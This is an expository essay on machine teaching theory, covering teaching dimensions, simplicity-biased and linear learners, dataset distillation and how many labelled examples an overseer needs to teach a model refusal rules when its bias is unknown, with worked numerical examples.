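A common proposal for a learner that might have to learn anything is to prefer simple rules. *Finite Biased Teaching with Infinite Concept Classes* (Hernández-Orallo and Telle, 2018) considers the infinite class of all yes/no rules that a computer program can follow. Without a preference among these rules, no finite number of examples pins down any of them. The learner in the paper's model adopts the shortest program that fits the examples. Only finitely many programs are as short as the target's or shorter, so a finite number of examples can rule out all of those that follow a different rule.

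There is still no upper limit that holds for all rules, so Hernández-Orallo and Telle calculate an average. They assume that the probability of the teacher wanting a given rule is proportional to 2^−*k*, where *k* is the length in bits of the rule's shortest program. For one way of encoding programs, they find that the average number of examples is at most 1 + √2, or about 2.4. However, their proof counts only half as many programs of each length as the encoding allows, and counting all of them raises the bound to about 4.8. Both bounds are small for a class that contains every computable rule.

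Much of that comes from the averaging, though. Under this encoding, half the probability falls on a single one-bit program, a quarter on two three-bit programs, and an eighth on four five-bit programs, so seven programs share seven-eighths of the probability. For rules with 41-bit programs, which are still short, the same calculation gives a bound of about 2,900 examples. Hernández-Orallo and Telle acknowledge that very simple rules dominate, and note that one can choose the machine and encoding to spread the probability more evenly up to any given length, before it starts to fall.

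There is also no general way to compute the shortest program for a rule. A learner whose preference also takes running time into account can find the target by trying programs in order. But the teacher still can't always find the smallest teaching set, because she would have to know whether two programs follow the same rule, and no algorithm can always decide that.

The problem becomes solvable for finite-state machines, simple devices that read a string one symbol at a time and have a fixed number of internal states. The learner prefers machines with fewer states. Hernández-Orallo and Telle prove that two machines with at most *k* states that follow different rules must disagree on some string of at most 2*k* − 2 symbols. A teacher can therefore pin down the rule by labelling every string up to that length. With two symbols, this takes 31 examples for three states and 524,287 for ten. These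 numbers are crude upper limits, and a careful teacher would usually need far fewer.

A learner can also adopt the right rule without much confidence in it. In one example, the target rule has a prior probability of 5%. Two labels make it the most probable rule, but only at about 56%. A third label raises that to 71% without changing the learner's choice. A teaching set contains the fewest examples needed to lead the learner to the right rule, so an overseer who wants the learner to be sure has to provide more.

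### The limit that no bias escapes

Whatever its bias, a learner turns a list of examples into a rule. With *N* inputs and two labels there are 2*N* possible examples. A list of up to *k* examples has *k* places, each of which holds one of these examples or stays empty, so there are at most (2*N* + 1)^*k* different lists. Each list leads to one rule. To be able to teach any of *M* rules, the overseer therefore needs

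(2*N* + 1)^*k* ≥ *M*, or *k* ≥ log₂ *M* / log₂(2*N* + 1).

With a million inputs, one example can convey at most log₂(2,000,001) bits, or about 20.9. Picking one of 2^1000 rules takes 1,000 bits, and 1,000 / 20.9 is about 47.8, so the overseer needs at least 48 examples for some of the rules, even if she and the learner collude.

Allowing inputs of any length seems to get around this, because there are then infinitely many possible inputs and a single example can convey any amount of information. That is a reason to measure the total length of the examples in bits, called the teaching size, as well as their number.

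Without collusion the limit is higher. In a non-clashing scheme one can pad every teaching set to exactly *k* inputs, and two rules that use the same inputs must differ in their labels. As Simon explains, this leaves room for at most

2^*k* × (the number of ways to choose *k* inputs out of *N*)

rules. For 2^1000 rules on a million inputs, *k* has to be at least 62. Simon also lowers the limit on the number of rules by a factor that grows like the square root of *k*, but that is too little to change the 62.

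For some classes, even the best bias needs many more examples than the counting limit. For the class of all 2^1000 rules for labelling the 1,000 requests, that limit is 92 examples with collusion. Each rule has 1,000 neighbours, each of which differs from it on one request. Two neighbours clash unless at least one of them has the request on which they differ in its teaching set. Teaching sets must therefore contain at least 500 requests on average.

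Five hundred examples are enough. The teacher divides the requests into 500 pairs and shows one labelled request from each. If it is the first of the pair, the learner gives the second the same label. If it is the second, the learner gives the first the opposite label. No two of the four possible labellings of a pair clash. The best collusion-free bias therefore halves the number of examples for the hardest rule, from 1,000 to 500. A ranking does not reduce the number, because the rule at the bottom still takes 1,000 examples.

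The counting argument also limits how many rules a learner with any given bias can learn from a few examples. In this class, lists of up to 50 examples can lead to at most 2,001^50 rules, or about 2^548, which is less than one in every 2^451. A learner that prefers rules with fewer exceptions can learn "never" and every rule with up to 50 exceptions from at most 50 examples. Almost all the other rules in the class have several hundred exceptions, and each exception needs its own example.

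## What numbers are known for learners trained by optimisation?

The learners described so far choose among the rules consistent with their examples. A modern training procedure instead adjusts a model's weights, the numbers inside it, to reduce a measure of error. The result is the one rule those weights produce when training stops, and it may contradict some of the examples. Finding a teaching set for such a learner therefore requires working out which weights the optimisation will end with.

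The number of labels a learner needs depends on how it chooses among the rules that fit them, even when the rule is a single cut-off. Suppose the cut-off for refusing a request can be any real number, not just a whole one. Any finite set of labels leaves a range of possible cut-offs, so the teaching dimension is infinite for a learner with no preference among them. A support vector machine (SVM), a standard method for sorting inputs into two groups, puts its boundary halfway between the nearest examples on either side. Two labels, "answer" at 436 and "refuse" at 438, therefore teach it a cut-off of exactly 437.

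### Ridge regression, support vector machines and logistic regression

Liu and Zhu's *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* gives the first exact numbers for learners of this kind. A linear learner gives each input *x* a score *θ*·*x*, which is a weighted sum of its features, and training chooses the weights *θ* that minimise

(the sum of the losses on the examples) + (*λ*/2)‖*θ*‖².

The loss measures how badly the score fits an example's label. The second term, the regulariser, penalises large weights, and *λ* sets its strength. ‖*θ*‖ is the length of the weight vector.

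The three learners differ in their losses. Ridge regression predicts a number, and its loss is half the squared error. The SVM and logistic regression sort inputs into two groups by whether the score is positive or negative. The SVM's loss is zero when the score is at least 1 for an example in the positive group, or at most −1 for one in the negative group. Logistic regression's loss keeps shrinking as the score improves but never reaches zero.

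The table gives the size of the smallest teaching set for each learner. The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. Some learners have an offset, a constant added to every score, which the regulariser does not penalise.

| What the overseer wants to teach | Ridge regression | SVM | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact weights, no offset | 1 | ⌈*λ*‖*θ*‖²⌉ | ⌈*λ*‖*θ*‖² / 0.2785⌉ |
| Exact weights and offset | 2 | 2⌈*λ*‖*θ*‖² / 2⌉ | 2⌈*λ*‖*θ*‖² / 0.557⌉ |
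| Decision boundary, no offset | – | 1 | 1 |
| Decision boundary with offset | – | 2 | 2 |

With an offset, the true numbers for exact weights in the last two columns may be one lower than shown, because rounding in the proofs leaves a small gap.

If the target weights have length 10 and there is no offset, an SVM needs one example and logistic regression needs four when *λ* = 0.01. With *λ* = 0.1 they need 10 and 36, and with *λ* = 1 they need 100 and 360. These counts are the same for any number of features.

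The SVM formula holds because, at the end of training, the examples must pull the weights away from zero as hard as the regulariser pulls them towards it. Along the direction of the target weights, the regulariser's pull is *λ*‖*θ*‖². An SVM example stops pulling once its score passes 1, so it can contribute at most 1 to the balance, and the overseer needs at least *λ*‖*θ*‖² examples. In logistic regression, an example can contribute at most about 0.2785. Liu and Zhu's teaching sets for the no-offset case consist of one example repeated, so an overseer who needs 100 examples can give the same one 100 times.

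Ridge regression needs only one example because its labels are numbers, and the overseer can increase an example's influence as much as she likes by exaggerating its label. Zhu and colleagues work this out for a single weight. Suppose the target weight is 2, the regularisation strength *λ* is 1 and the input is 1. The true label is 2, but the regulariser shrinks the learned weight to 1, so the overseer has to give the label 4 to teach a weight of 2. With true labels she can only get close to the target. For example, an input of 10 with its true label of 20 teaches a weight of about 1.98.

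A regulariser also reduces the number of examples needed, greatly so for a learner with many weights, because it determines whatever the examples don't. Without one, the learner needs at least as many examples as weights, since the weights can change in any direction the examples don't constrain without affecting the loss. For SVMs and logistic regression, however, increasing the regularisation beyond some point raises the number again.

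### Two examples for a boundary in any dimension

An overseer who wants requests sorted correctly doesn't need exact weights. Doubling all the weights and the offset leaves every score on the same side of zero, so the decision boundary doesn't move. She can therefore aim for a rescaled version of the target with weights small enough to need only two examples.

The two examples are mirror images across the desired boundary, one labelled "refuse" and the other "answer". The SVM places its boundary halfway between them, at right angles to the line that joins them, so it learns the desired boundary from these two examples, however many features there are.

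The earlier rule "refuse if at least three of five warning signs are present" needed 20 examples when the learner had no preference. An SVM can learn it from two, a request with all five signs labelled "refuse" and a request with none labelled "answer". The SVM puts its boundary halfway between them, at 2.5 signs, and gives every sign the same weight because the examples don't distinguish between the signs. The rule "never refuse" needed 1,048,576 examples with 20 features and no preference. An SVM needs only one example, labelled "answer", because the SVM with the smallest weights that fits it answers everything.

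The two examples have to be at least √(2*λ*) apart. If they are closer, the regulariser stops the SVM from separating them fully, and the boundary has the right orientation but its position is not determined. In the three-of-five case the examples are √5 apart, so the construction works as long as *λ* is no more than 2.5.

This result applies when the overseer can construct any point in space as an example. To teach "at least four of five signs" with two examples, she could label an input with all five warning signs at 1 as "refuse" and an input with all five at 0.4 as "answer", but no real request has 0.4 of a warning sign. Zhu and colleagues distinguish this constructive teaching from pool-based teaching, where the teacher has to choose from a stock of real items such as documents. The overseer of a language model can write new requests, but they have to be text.

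### Curved boundaries

Kernel methods extend linear learners to curved boundaries. A kernel is a function that measures how similar two inputs are, and a learner that uses one behaves like a linear learner with many extra features. With a polynomial kernel of degree 2, for instance, the features are all products of two original features.

*The Teaching Dimension of Kernel Perceptron* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) studies a learner with no regulariser whose loss is zero for any example on the correct side of the boundary. In the linear case, the number of examples the learner needs grows in proportion to the number of features, *d*. One teaching set for three features has four examples. Three lie on the boundary and point in directions that cancel out, which forces the learner's boundary to contain all three. The fourth shows which side is positive.

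For a polynomial kernel of degree *k*, the number grows in proportion to the number of extra features,

(*d* + *k* − 1 choose *k*),

provided that enough suitable examples exist on the boundary. With 20 original features, this comes to 210 for degree 2, 1,540 for degree 3 and 42,504 for degree 5.

The popular Gaussian kernel, which judges similarity by distance, corresponds to infinitely many features, and no finite set of examples teaches every target exactly. Kumar and colleagues therefore also count the examples needed to bring the learner's average loss within *ε* of the target's. Under some further assumptions, they obtain an upper bound of

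*d*^O(log²(1/*ε*)).

Here O(…) means "at most proportional to". Going from *ε* = 0.1 to *ε* = 0.01 makes the exponent four times as large.

Qian, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *The Teaching Dimension of Regularized Kernel Learners*, added a regulariser. The linear learner then needs one example instead of a number proportional to *d*, as long as the regularisation is weak enough. The polynomial learner never needs more examples than the number of extra features, and for some targets it needs fewer. In one numerical case with squared-error loss, the regulariser reduced the number needed from four to two. The Gaussian learner still can't learn every target exactly from a finite set, but the bound for an error of *ε* falls to O(1/*ε*²), so reducing the error from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the bound about 100-fold.

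Regularised learners need fewer examples because the rule they learn is always a weighted combination of their training examples. Any part of the rule that the examples don't affect stays at zero. If the target rule is a combination of comparisons with *m* particular inputs, then *m* examples can teach it. Without a regulariser, the examples must also rule out every other combination of features.

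The two sets of results are not perfectly comparable, because Qian and colleagues use squared-error and SVM losses instead of the loss that Kumar and colleagues chose. The number of pieces can also be large for real data. Qian and colleagues took the rule that a Gaussian learner finds from a whole dataset as the target, and measured the excess loss of simpler rules. Their baseline was the excess loss after training on a small random sample. Five pieces were enough to reach a fifth of that baseline for a toy dataset of two interlocking half-moons, but a dataset of sonar echoes needed 149 and one of census records needed more than 400.

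### Neural networks and the "narrow teacher"

For neural networks, the closest results concern random examples, not chosen ones. Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, analyse a learner that sets all the weights of a network at random, checks whether the network gets every training example right, and starts again if it doesn't. Let *p* be the probability that a network with random weights computes the target rule. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, the learner's error is below *ε* if it has

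*N* ≥ (−ln *p* + 3 ln(2/*δ*)) / *ε*

random examples. The reasoning is that the learner will hit on the target after about 1/*p* attempts, so it is effectively choosing from a list of 1/*p* rules, and the examples only have to eliminate the bad ones on that list. If one random network in a million computes the target, about 2,500 examples are enough for an error of 1% with 95% confidence.

For most networks *p* is far smaller than that, but it can be much larger than the number of weights suggests. Suppose that a small network, the "narrow teacher", could compute the target rule. (No person or machine teaches anything here. The small network only has to exist.) A large network computes the same rule whenever it contains a copy of the small one and the remaining neurons are switched off, and the weights going into a switched-off neuron can be anything. A huge number of weight settings therefore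 produce the same simple rule. For networks in which every neuron has its own multiplier and every weight takes one of *Q* values,

−ln *p* ≤ [sum over layers of (*d\**ₗ *d\**ₗ₋₁ + 2*d*ₗ)] × ln *Q*,

where *d*ₗ is the width of layer *l* in the large network and *d\**ₗ its width in the small one.

For example, take a network with 100 inputs, two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons each and 16 possible values per weight. If a network with two hidden layers of five neurons each could compute the target, the bound is about 1.3 million random examples for 1% error with 95% confidence. A bound based only on the number of weights in the large network is about 306 million. So random weights have an inductive bias towards rules that small networks can compute, even though nobody built it in.

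Buzaglo and colleagues also found that, for ResNet18, an ImageNet classifier with an error of about 30%, their bound holds if a version with an eighth of the channels in each layer (about 241,000 weights in all) could label the images correctly. Nobody knows whether such a network exists. The theory also assumes a learner that guesses weights, which nobody uses to train networks because it becomes impractical beyond a few dozen examples. The link to ordinary training rests on small experiments in which networks with guessed weights did about as well on new inputs as trained ones.

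Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2026), in *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity*, extend the argument to transformers. They start from C-RASP, a small programming language whose programs count symbols and compare the counts, and can be translated into transformer weights. One such program, with seven operations and nine variables, checks whether a string of parentheses is balanced. A transformer with *L* layers of width *d* can learn to do this check from a number of random examples proportional to *Ld*/*ε*. Doubling the width therefore doubles this bound, whereas a bound proportional to the number of weights would quadruple. They describe their bounds as preliminary and do not test them on trained transformers.

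These bounds cover only average error on inputs like the training examples. The results are much less encouraging for a transformer that should also be right on inputs longer than any it has seen. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that no algorithm can work out, for C-RASP programs in general, how long the training strings must be. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) shows that for two restricted versions of C-RASP, the required number of examples grows exponentially with the size of the smallest program for the rule.

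### Teaching sets found by computer

Dataset distillation finds small training sets for neural networks by trial and error instead of proof. A typical method starts with a few images and adjusts their pixels until a network trained on them does well on the original task. The resulting images are an approximate teaching set for that network, and nobody knows whether a smaller set would do as well.

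Researchers then train other types of network on the same images. *Hyperbolic Dataset Distillation* (2025) reports results for four established methods on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. Each method uses ConvNet, a simple image network, to produce ten images per category, or 100 in total. The table shows the percentage of new photographs that each network classifies correctly.

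| Method | ConvNet | AlexNet | VGG11 | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSA | 52.1 | 35.9 | 43.2 | 35.9 |
| KIP | 47.6 | 24.4 | 42.1 | 36.8 |
| DM | 48.9 | 38.8 | 42.1 | 41.2 |
| IDM | 53.0 | 44.6 | 47.8 | 44.6 |

Accuracy falls by 5 to 23 percentage points when the network is changed. The largest drop is for KIP, whose images are only about half as effective for AlexNet as for ConvNet. Some of the loss may occur because larger networks can do badly with any set of 100 images. But the network alone can't explain KIP's 23-point loss on AlexNet, since IDM loses only 8 points on the same network.

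*DIVER* (2026) attributes the problem to these methods adjusting pixels while repeatedly training a network. This takes so much computation that the network has to be simple, and the images pick up patterns suited to that particular network. *Fair Dataset Distillation via Cross-Group Barycenter Alignment* (2026) treats good transfer between networks as a sign that a dataset does not depend on one network's inductive bias.

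Some newer teaching sets transfer well between learners. *Diffusion Models as Dataset Distillation Priors* (2025) used an image generator to produce 50 images for each of 200 categories. Three networks of increasing size, ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, reached 50.3%, 53.6% and 54.7% accuracy when trained on these images, compared with about 62% for each when trained on the full dataset. But all three belong to the same family, and the labels were probabilities for every category, which carry more information than a single category name. *Difficulty-Aware Statistical Matching for Dataset Distillation* (2026) reports good results on a small transformer as well as on ResNets. A teaching set can therefore work for several learners, though one optimised for a single learner may not.

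### No number for fine-tuning a language model

Nobody has worked out a teaching dimension for fine-tuning a large language model. The proofs for linear learners rely on training that always ends at the same weights, wherever it starts, but the result of fine-tuning depends on the pretrained weights, the order of the examples and when the developer stops. The overseer also can't write down her target as a set of weights, and an enormous number of different weight settings would produce behaviour she would accept.

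A linear model gives some idea of what the number would depend on. Suppose an SVM without an offset starts from pretrained weights *θ*₀, and the regulariser penalises distance from *θ*₀ instead of distance from zero. The same balance of forces then shows that teaching the exact weights *θ* takes at least

*λ* *θ*·(*θ* − *θ*₀)

examples. With *λ* = 1 and target weights of length 10, this is 100 if the pretrained weights are all zero, but only 10 if each of them is already at 90% of its target value. If pretraining has left the weights pointing the opposite way, at −*θ*, it is 200.

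## What happens when the overseer does not know the learner's bias?

The overseers in the earlier examples knew which rules their learners preferred. The overseer of a large language model only partly knows this, so she may need almost as many labelled examples as she would if the model had no helpful bias.

The single-exception class again has 1,000 possible requests for a customer's home address, and the overseer wants "never". This time the learner prefers 50 of the exception rules to "never" and ranks the other 950 below it. If the overseer knows which 50, she labels those requests "don't" and the learner adopts "never". If she doesn't know and must choose all her examples in advance, she has to label all 1,000 requests, because any she leaves out might be one of the 50.

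She needs nearly as many labels even if the 50 requests are chosen at random. If she labels 900 requests, she has less than a 1% chance of covering all 50. To be 95% confident of covering them all, she needs 999 labels, because the one unlabelled request still has a 5% chance of being among the 50.

The overseer does much better if she can see the learner's current rule. Suppose the learner starts with the rule that makes an exception for request 612. She labels that request "don't", the learner moves to the next rule in its ranking, and after at most 50 corrections it arrives at "never". She doesn't have to know the bias beforehand, because she learns it from the mistakes.

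With a large model, though, the overseer usually sees only the answers, not the rules behind them. Each version of this learner answers 999 requests correctly and one wrongly, and she may have to read nearly all the answers to find the wrong one. After she corrects it, the next mistake may be on a request whose answer she has already approved. If a program can compare new answers with her earlier verdicts, she needs to judge each request only once. But she can't skip any, because the mistake could be on the request she skipped.

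| What the overseer can do | Labels she gives | Answers she judges |
|---|---|---|
| She knows the 50 preferred exceptions | 50 | 0 |
| She doesn't know them and chooses all examples in advance | 1,000 | 0 |
| She sees each current rule and corrects it | up to 50 | 0 |
| She sees only answers and corrects the wrong ones | up to 50 | 1,000 |

A correction is a label added to the training set, and an inspection is a check of the learner's current behaviour. Interaction can greatly reduce the number of corrections without reducing the number of inspections.

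### Examples chosen in advance

Dasgupta, Hsu and colleagues (2019), in *Teaching a black-box learner*, proved that a teacher who doesn't know the learner's rule class and doesn't interact with the learner can do no better than giving random examples. Their learner always adopts a rule from its class that fits every example so far, and the class contains the target rule.

One of their two proofs uses the single-exception class. Divide the 1,000 requests into 20 groups of 50, and suppose the learner considers only "never" and the rules whose single exception is in one particular group. If the teacher knows which group, 50 labels are enough. If she doesn't, she needs all 1,000 labels to have a set that works for each of the 20 possible learners.

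The other proof shows that knowing where the true boundary lies doesn't help. Suppose each request has 500 scores, and the learner bases its cut-off on just one of them. There are 500 dangerous requests, whose scores are all positive, and 500 safe ones, which are their mirror images. The overseer wants a cut-off at zero. Each dangerous request has a score of 1 in one place, a different place for each request, and scores of at least 2 everywhere else. For a learner that looks only at the 37th score, the borderline cases are the dangerous request with its 1 in 37th place and that request's mirror image, so labelling those two is enough. But if the overseer doesn't know which score the learner uses and leaves out that dangerous request, the learner can put its cut-off at 1.5 and answer it. Leaving out any other request allows a similar mistake, because each one is borderline for some learner,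 so she needs all 1,000 labels again.

*Learner-aware Teaching* (2019) reports a similar finding for learners that infer a goal from demonstrations and then pursue it within constraints of their own. A teacher who doesn't know those constraints and gets no feedback generally can't do better than one who ignores them.

### One training set for several possible biases

An overseer who has narrowed the learner's bias down to a few possibilities might work out a teaching set for each and give the learner all of them. This works for learners that rank the rules, because extra correct labels never undo what they have learned. The number of labelled examples needed is at most the sum of the sizes of the sets.

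For other learners, the combined set can teach the wrong rule. Suppose the cut-off can be any real number, the overseer wants 437, and she doesn't know which of two learners she has. One is the SVM from before, which puts its cut-off halfway between "answer" at 436 and "refuse" at 438. The other puts its cut-off at the lowest score it has seen refused, so it needs only "refuse" at 437. If she gives all three examples, the second learner gets the cut-off right, but the third example moves the SVM's cut-off from 437 to 436.5, even though every label is correct. The learner in the earlier example that switched to refusing questions about poisons had the same weakness.

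No set of correct labels gives both learners a cut-off of exactly 437. But the overseer can get close by labelling 436.99 "answer" and 437 "refuse", which leaves the SVM's cut-off off by 0.005.

Zhu, Liu and Lopes (2017), in *No Learner Left Behind*, worked out what such a compromise costs. Their setting is a classroom in which one lecture has to serve every student, but the mathematics is the same for a single learner with an unknown bias. Two ridge regression learners with different regularisation strengths can't both learn a non-zero weight exactly from the same examples. If the overseer accepts an error of up to *e* in the learned weight, if no input is larger than 1, and if the strength *λ* lies somewhere between *λ*₁ and *λ*₂, the number of examples she needs is

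(*λ*₂ − *λ*₁)|*θ*| / (2*e*) − (*λ*₁ + *λ*₂)/2,

rounded up, and at least one. (If the target weight *θ* is itself within *e* of zero, she needs none.)

In the earlier example with a target weight of 2, one exaggerated label was enough to teach the exact weight to a learner with a known *λ* of 1. If the overseer knows only that *λ* is between 1 and 3, she needs 18 examples to get within 0.1 of the target and 198 to get within 0.01. If she knows that *λ* is between 1 and 1.2, one example is enough to get within 0.1. So she doesn't need to know the bias exactly, but how precisely she needs to know it depends on the accuracy she wants. More examples help because they gradually reduce the regulariser's effect, whatever its strength.

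Zhu, Liu and Lopes also let the teacher split the class into sections with separate lectures. In their second setting, each student starts with a guess at a number and moves it towards the average of the examples. Suppose the guesses range from 0 to 100, the teacher wants everyone within 1 of the truth, and each student gives the initial guess as much weight as ten examples. A single lecture then takes 490 examples, but if the teacher splits the class into 46 sections of students with similar guesses, each section needs only one. An overseer with one learner can get the same benefit by testing it before teaching to find out which section it would belong to.

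### Teaching by correcting mistakes

*Teaching a black-box learner* gives a method for a teacher who can test the learner between examples. She knows the right label for every input but knows only a limit on the size of the learner's class. In each round, she finds all the inputs that the learner's current rule gets wrong. Every input has a weight, which starts very small, and she doubles the weights of the wrongly labelled inputs until those weights add up to at least 1. Each input also has a random threshold, and she adds the input to the training set when its weight passes that threshold. Inputs that the learner gets wrong round after round are therefore the most likely to become examples.

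Let *N* be the number of inputs, *M* the number of rules in the learner's class and *t* the size of the smallest teaching set, which a fully informed teacher would use. As *Teaching a black-box learner* proves, the average number of examples is at most

(1 + *t* log₂(2*N*)) × (ln *M* + ln(1/*δ*)),

where *δ* is the chance that the method takes more than about *t* log₂(2*N*) rounds. With a million inputs, 2^100 rules, a smallest teaching set of ten examples and a *δ* of 5%, this comes to about 15,200 examples. That is 1,500 times as many as the informed teacher needs, but only 1.5% of the million that a teacher without interaction might need.

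The bound can also be useless. For a learner that considers only "never" and 50 exceptions out of 1,000, it comes to about 3,800 examples, nearly four times the number of requests. Correcting each mistake takes at most 50 examples, because every correction eliminates at least one rule. The weighting is worthwhile when the class has too many rules to eliminate one at a time.

Dasgupta and colleagues tried using the method to shrink training sets. On 4,000 points in the shape of two half-moons, an SVM trained on 19 examples, which the method added in five batches, came within one percentage point of its accuracy on the full data. On MNIST, a collection of 60,000 handwritten digits, the method needed 4,445 examples.

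Cicalese and colleagues refined and extended the method in 2020. *Time-Constrained Learning* (Filho, Laber and colleagues, 2022) reports that in those experiments the method reached a given accuracy on the training data with significantly fewer examples than random selection. The guarantees also improve for learners that are more helpful than the worst case. For example, if a learner considers all 1,001 rules in the single-exception class and picks at random from those that still fit, it takes 500 corrections on average to arrive at "never", instead of 1,000.

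Fewer examples don't always mean less work. Filho and colleagues compared the refined method with random selection on 20 datasets under a time limit. The refined method did worse, partly because it adds few examples per round and so has to retrain the learner many times. If training time grows with the square of the number of examples, a million units of time are enough to build a training set of about 140 examples by adding one per round, or about 900 by doubling the set each round.

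They also warn against building a training set mostly out of mistakes, because it stops being representative of the inputs the learner will face. In their own method, about a fifth of the new examples in each round are mistakes and the rest are random, and this did better than both other methods. A learner that minimises average error adapts to the mix of examples as well as to their labels, so correct labels can also do harm if the overseer changes the mix by adding only corrections.

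### What inspections cost

The method in *Teaching a black-box learner* uses fewer examples by testing the learner heavily. With a million inputs and a smallest teaching set of ten examples, the method can take about 209 rounds of a million tests each. The paper therefore recommends it for machines, not human students.

No cleverer method lets the overseer avoid testing or labelling every input. Suppose the learner considers only two rules, "never" and "never, except on one particular input", and the overseer doesn't know which input that is. If she knew, labelling that input would be enough to teach "never". Because she doesn't, she has to test or label every input. If she skips one, she can't be sure the learner isn't treating it as the exception.

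Whether this matters depends on whether a program can recognise the learner's mistakes or a person has to. A program can quickly search a million answers for a customer's address, so the overseer only has to deal with the few that contain one. But no simple program can tell whether an explanation of a chemical process reveals too much. If a person has to judge that, she may need to make as many judgements as if she had labelled everything from the start. *Teaching a black-box learner* assumes that the teacher already has the right label for every input, so testing the learner takes only computing time, but the overseer of a language model doesn't have those labels.

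A learner that can report its own uncertainty makes the choice of labels easier. The paper describes a second method, in which the teacher goes through the inputs in random order and asks the learner whether all the rules that fit the labels so far give the same answer. She labels the input only if they don't. For the 1,000 risk scores with a cut-off of 437, this method needs about 14 labels on average, compared with two for a teacher who knows that the learner considers only cut-offs. For a learner that considers every rule in the single-exception class, the method needs all 1,000 labels, because the remaining rules never all give the same answer for an unlabelled input.

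Tests can also reveal more than a yes or a no. *Towards Black-box Iterative Machine Teaching* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2018) studies a teacher who represents inputs differently from the learner and can't see its weights, but knows what kind of model it is and how it trains. If the learner is linear and returns its exact score for an input, each answer gives her one equation, so *d* well-chosen questions determine all *d* weights as they appear in her own representation (20 questions for 20 features). She can then choose the examples that move the learner fastest towards the target. For some of these learners, the total number of questions and examples grows only with a power of the logarithm of the accuracy she wants.

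If the learner returns only "refuse" or "answer", the overseer can only estimate the weights, and she also has to know their overall length. *Interactively Teaching an Inverse Reinforcement Learner with Limited Feedback* (2023) uses a similar cycle for a learner that acts in an environment. The teacher picks a situation, watches what the learner does, estimates the learner's goal, and uses that estimate to choose the next demonstration.

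These methods work because a linear learner has few weights and responds simply to each example, unlike a neural network. *Iterative Teaching by Data Hallucination* (2022) calls the black-box teaching of neural learners a long-standing open challenge, and notes that the teacher has no target weights to aim for.

### A wrong estimate of the bias

An overseer may also wrongly believe she knows the learner's bias. *Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge* (Devidze, Mansouri and colleagues, 2020) studies a learner that keeps a score for every rule. The initial scores are its prior. After each example, the learner takes every rule that got the example wrong and multiplies its score by 1 − *η*, where *η* is the learning rate. It then picks a rule at random, with probability proportional to the scores. With *η* = 1, a single contradiction eliminates a rule, as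 in the classical theory.

If the overseer's estimate of every initial score is between 1 − *δ*₁ and 1 + *δ*₂ times the true value, and she aims for an average error of *ε*, the actual error is at most

*ε* × (1 + *δ*₂)/(1 − *δ*₁).

Estimates that are off by up to 50% therefore at most triple the error, for example from 1% to 3%. There is no such guarantee for the learning rate. However slightly the overseer misjudges it, some problems leave the learner wrong on at least half of all inputs.

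A case with two rules shows why. Suppose the learner starts with a score of 0.99 for the exception on request 612 and 0.01 for "never", and the overseer wants it to pick "never" at least 95% of the time. She believes that *η* is 0.9, so she expects each "don't" label on request 612 to multiply the exception's score by 0.1 and calculates that four labels are enough. If *η* is really 0.1, each label multiplies the score by 0.9, and after four labels the learner picks "never" only 1.5% of the time. She would need 72 labels to reach 95%.

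Now suppose she is right about the learning rate but the initial scores are actually 0.999 and 0.001, so the odds against "never" are ten times as long as she thought. After four labels, the learner picks the exception about 9% of the time, and a fifth label reduces that to 1%. An error in the prior affects the calculation only once, rather than compounding with every example as an error in the learning rate does.

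Devidze and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations of a learner that has to tell moths from butterflies, with 160 images and 67 candidate rules. Teaching still worked when the teacher's estimates of the learner's prior were off by as much as 80%. Overestimating the learning rate could leave the learner with a high error, and underestimating it led the teacher to use far too many examples. Most of these problems came from stopping at the wrong time, and the researchers suggest deciding when to stop by monitoring the learner's progress.

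The reassuring result about the prior requires the overseer's estimate to be within some factor of the truth for every rule, so she can't have overlooked any. This condition matters a great deal for language models. If it never occurs to her that the learner might favour the exception on request 612, her estimate of its score is zero, *δ*₁ is 1, and the bound is infinite. The same is true for the overseer who doesn't know about the 50 preferred exceptions.

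A poor model of the learner can be worse than none. In *Utility-based Adaptive Teaching Strategies using Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2023), simulated teachers briefly watched a learner, then chose a demonstration for it. Teachers with the right idea of how the learner makes decisions did better on average than those that ignored the differences between learners. Teachers that wrongly assumed the learner was highly rational misread its behaviour, and would have done better to choose the demonstration that was most useful on average across all learners.

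### Training past the target

Corrections also spread to inputs that the overseer didn't label, and how she should account for this depends on what she knows about the learner's bias on those inputs. In *Training for Alignment* (2026), Gao and Wolitzky conclude that optimal training over-corrects the learner, and that generalisation has no value if any pattern of bias is possible. The small example below, which is not from their paper, shows how both can happen.

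An assistant uses one cut-off for chemistry questions and another for biology questions, and each is 20 points too high. The overseer can train it only on chemistry. Each point she takes off the chemistry cut-off also lowers the biology cut-off by half a point. If she corrects chemistry exactly, biology is still 10 points too high, and the sum of the squared errors is 100. If she lowers the chemistry cut-off by 24 points instead, chemistry ends up 4 points too low and biology 8 points too high, so the sum is 80.

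In general, write *b*₁ for the error in the area she trains, *b*₂ for the error in the other area, and *k* for the fraction of a correction that spreads. The sum of squares is smallest when she lowers the first cut-off by

(*b*₁ + *k* *b*₂) / (1 + *k*²).

This is more than *b*₁ whenever *b*₂ is larger than *k* *b*₁, in which case an exact correction would leave the second area under-corrected. If she isn't sure about *b*₂, she can use her average estimate instead. If that estimate is 10 points for biology, she should correct chemistry by exactly 20, and if it is zero, by only 16.

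By the same reasoning, she should train on inputs from which corrections spread widely, and favour those where the bias is large. Suppose there are three areas in a row, each with a cut-off 20 points too high, and half of a correction spreads from each area to the next. If she trains on the middle area, she can reduce the sum of the squared errors to 133. If she trains on one at the end, she can only reduce it to 267. But if the cut-off in the third area is 60 points too high, she should train on that one, which leaves 114, whereas training on the middle one leaves 2,000.

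All of this requires the overseer to have some idea of the bias in the areas she doesn't train. Suppose she knows that chemistry is 20 points too high, but biology could be off by up to 20 points in either direction. If biology is 20 points too low, fully correcting chemistry also lowers biology by 10 points, leaving it 30 points too low. The sum of squares is then 900, which is worse than the 800 without any training. To minimise the worst-case sum, she should lower the chemistry cut-off by only 8 points, which gives 720. If the correction didn't spread at all, she could fix chemistry completely and the worst case would be 400. When she can't rule out any pattern of bias, she can't count on generalisation to help and has to train on each area separately.

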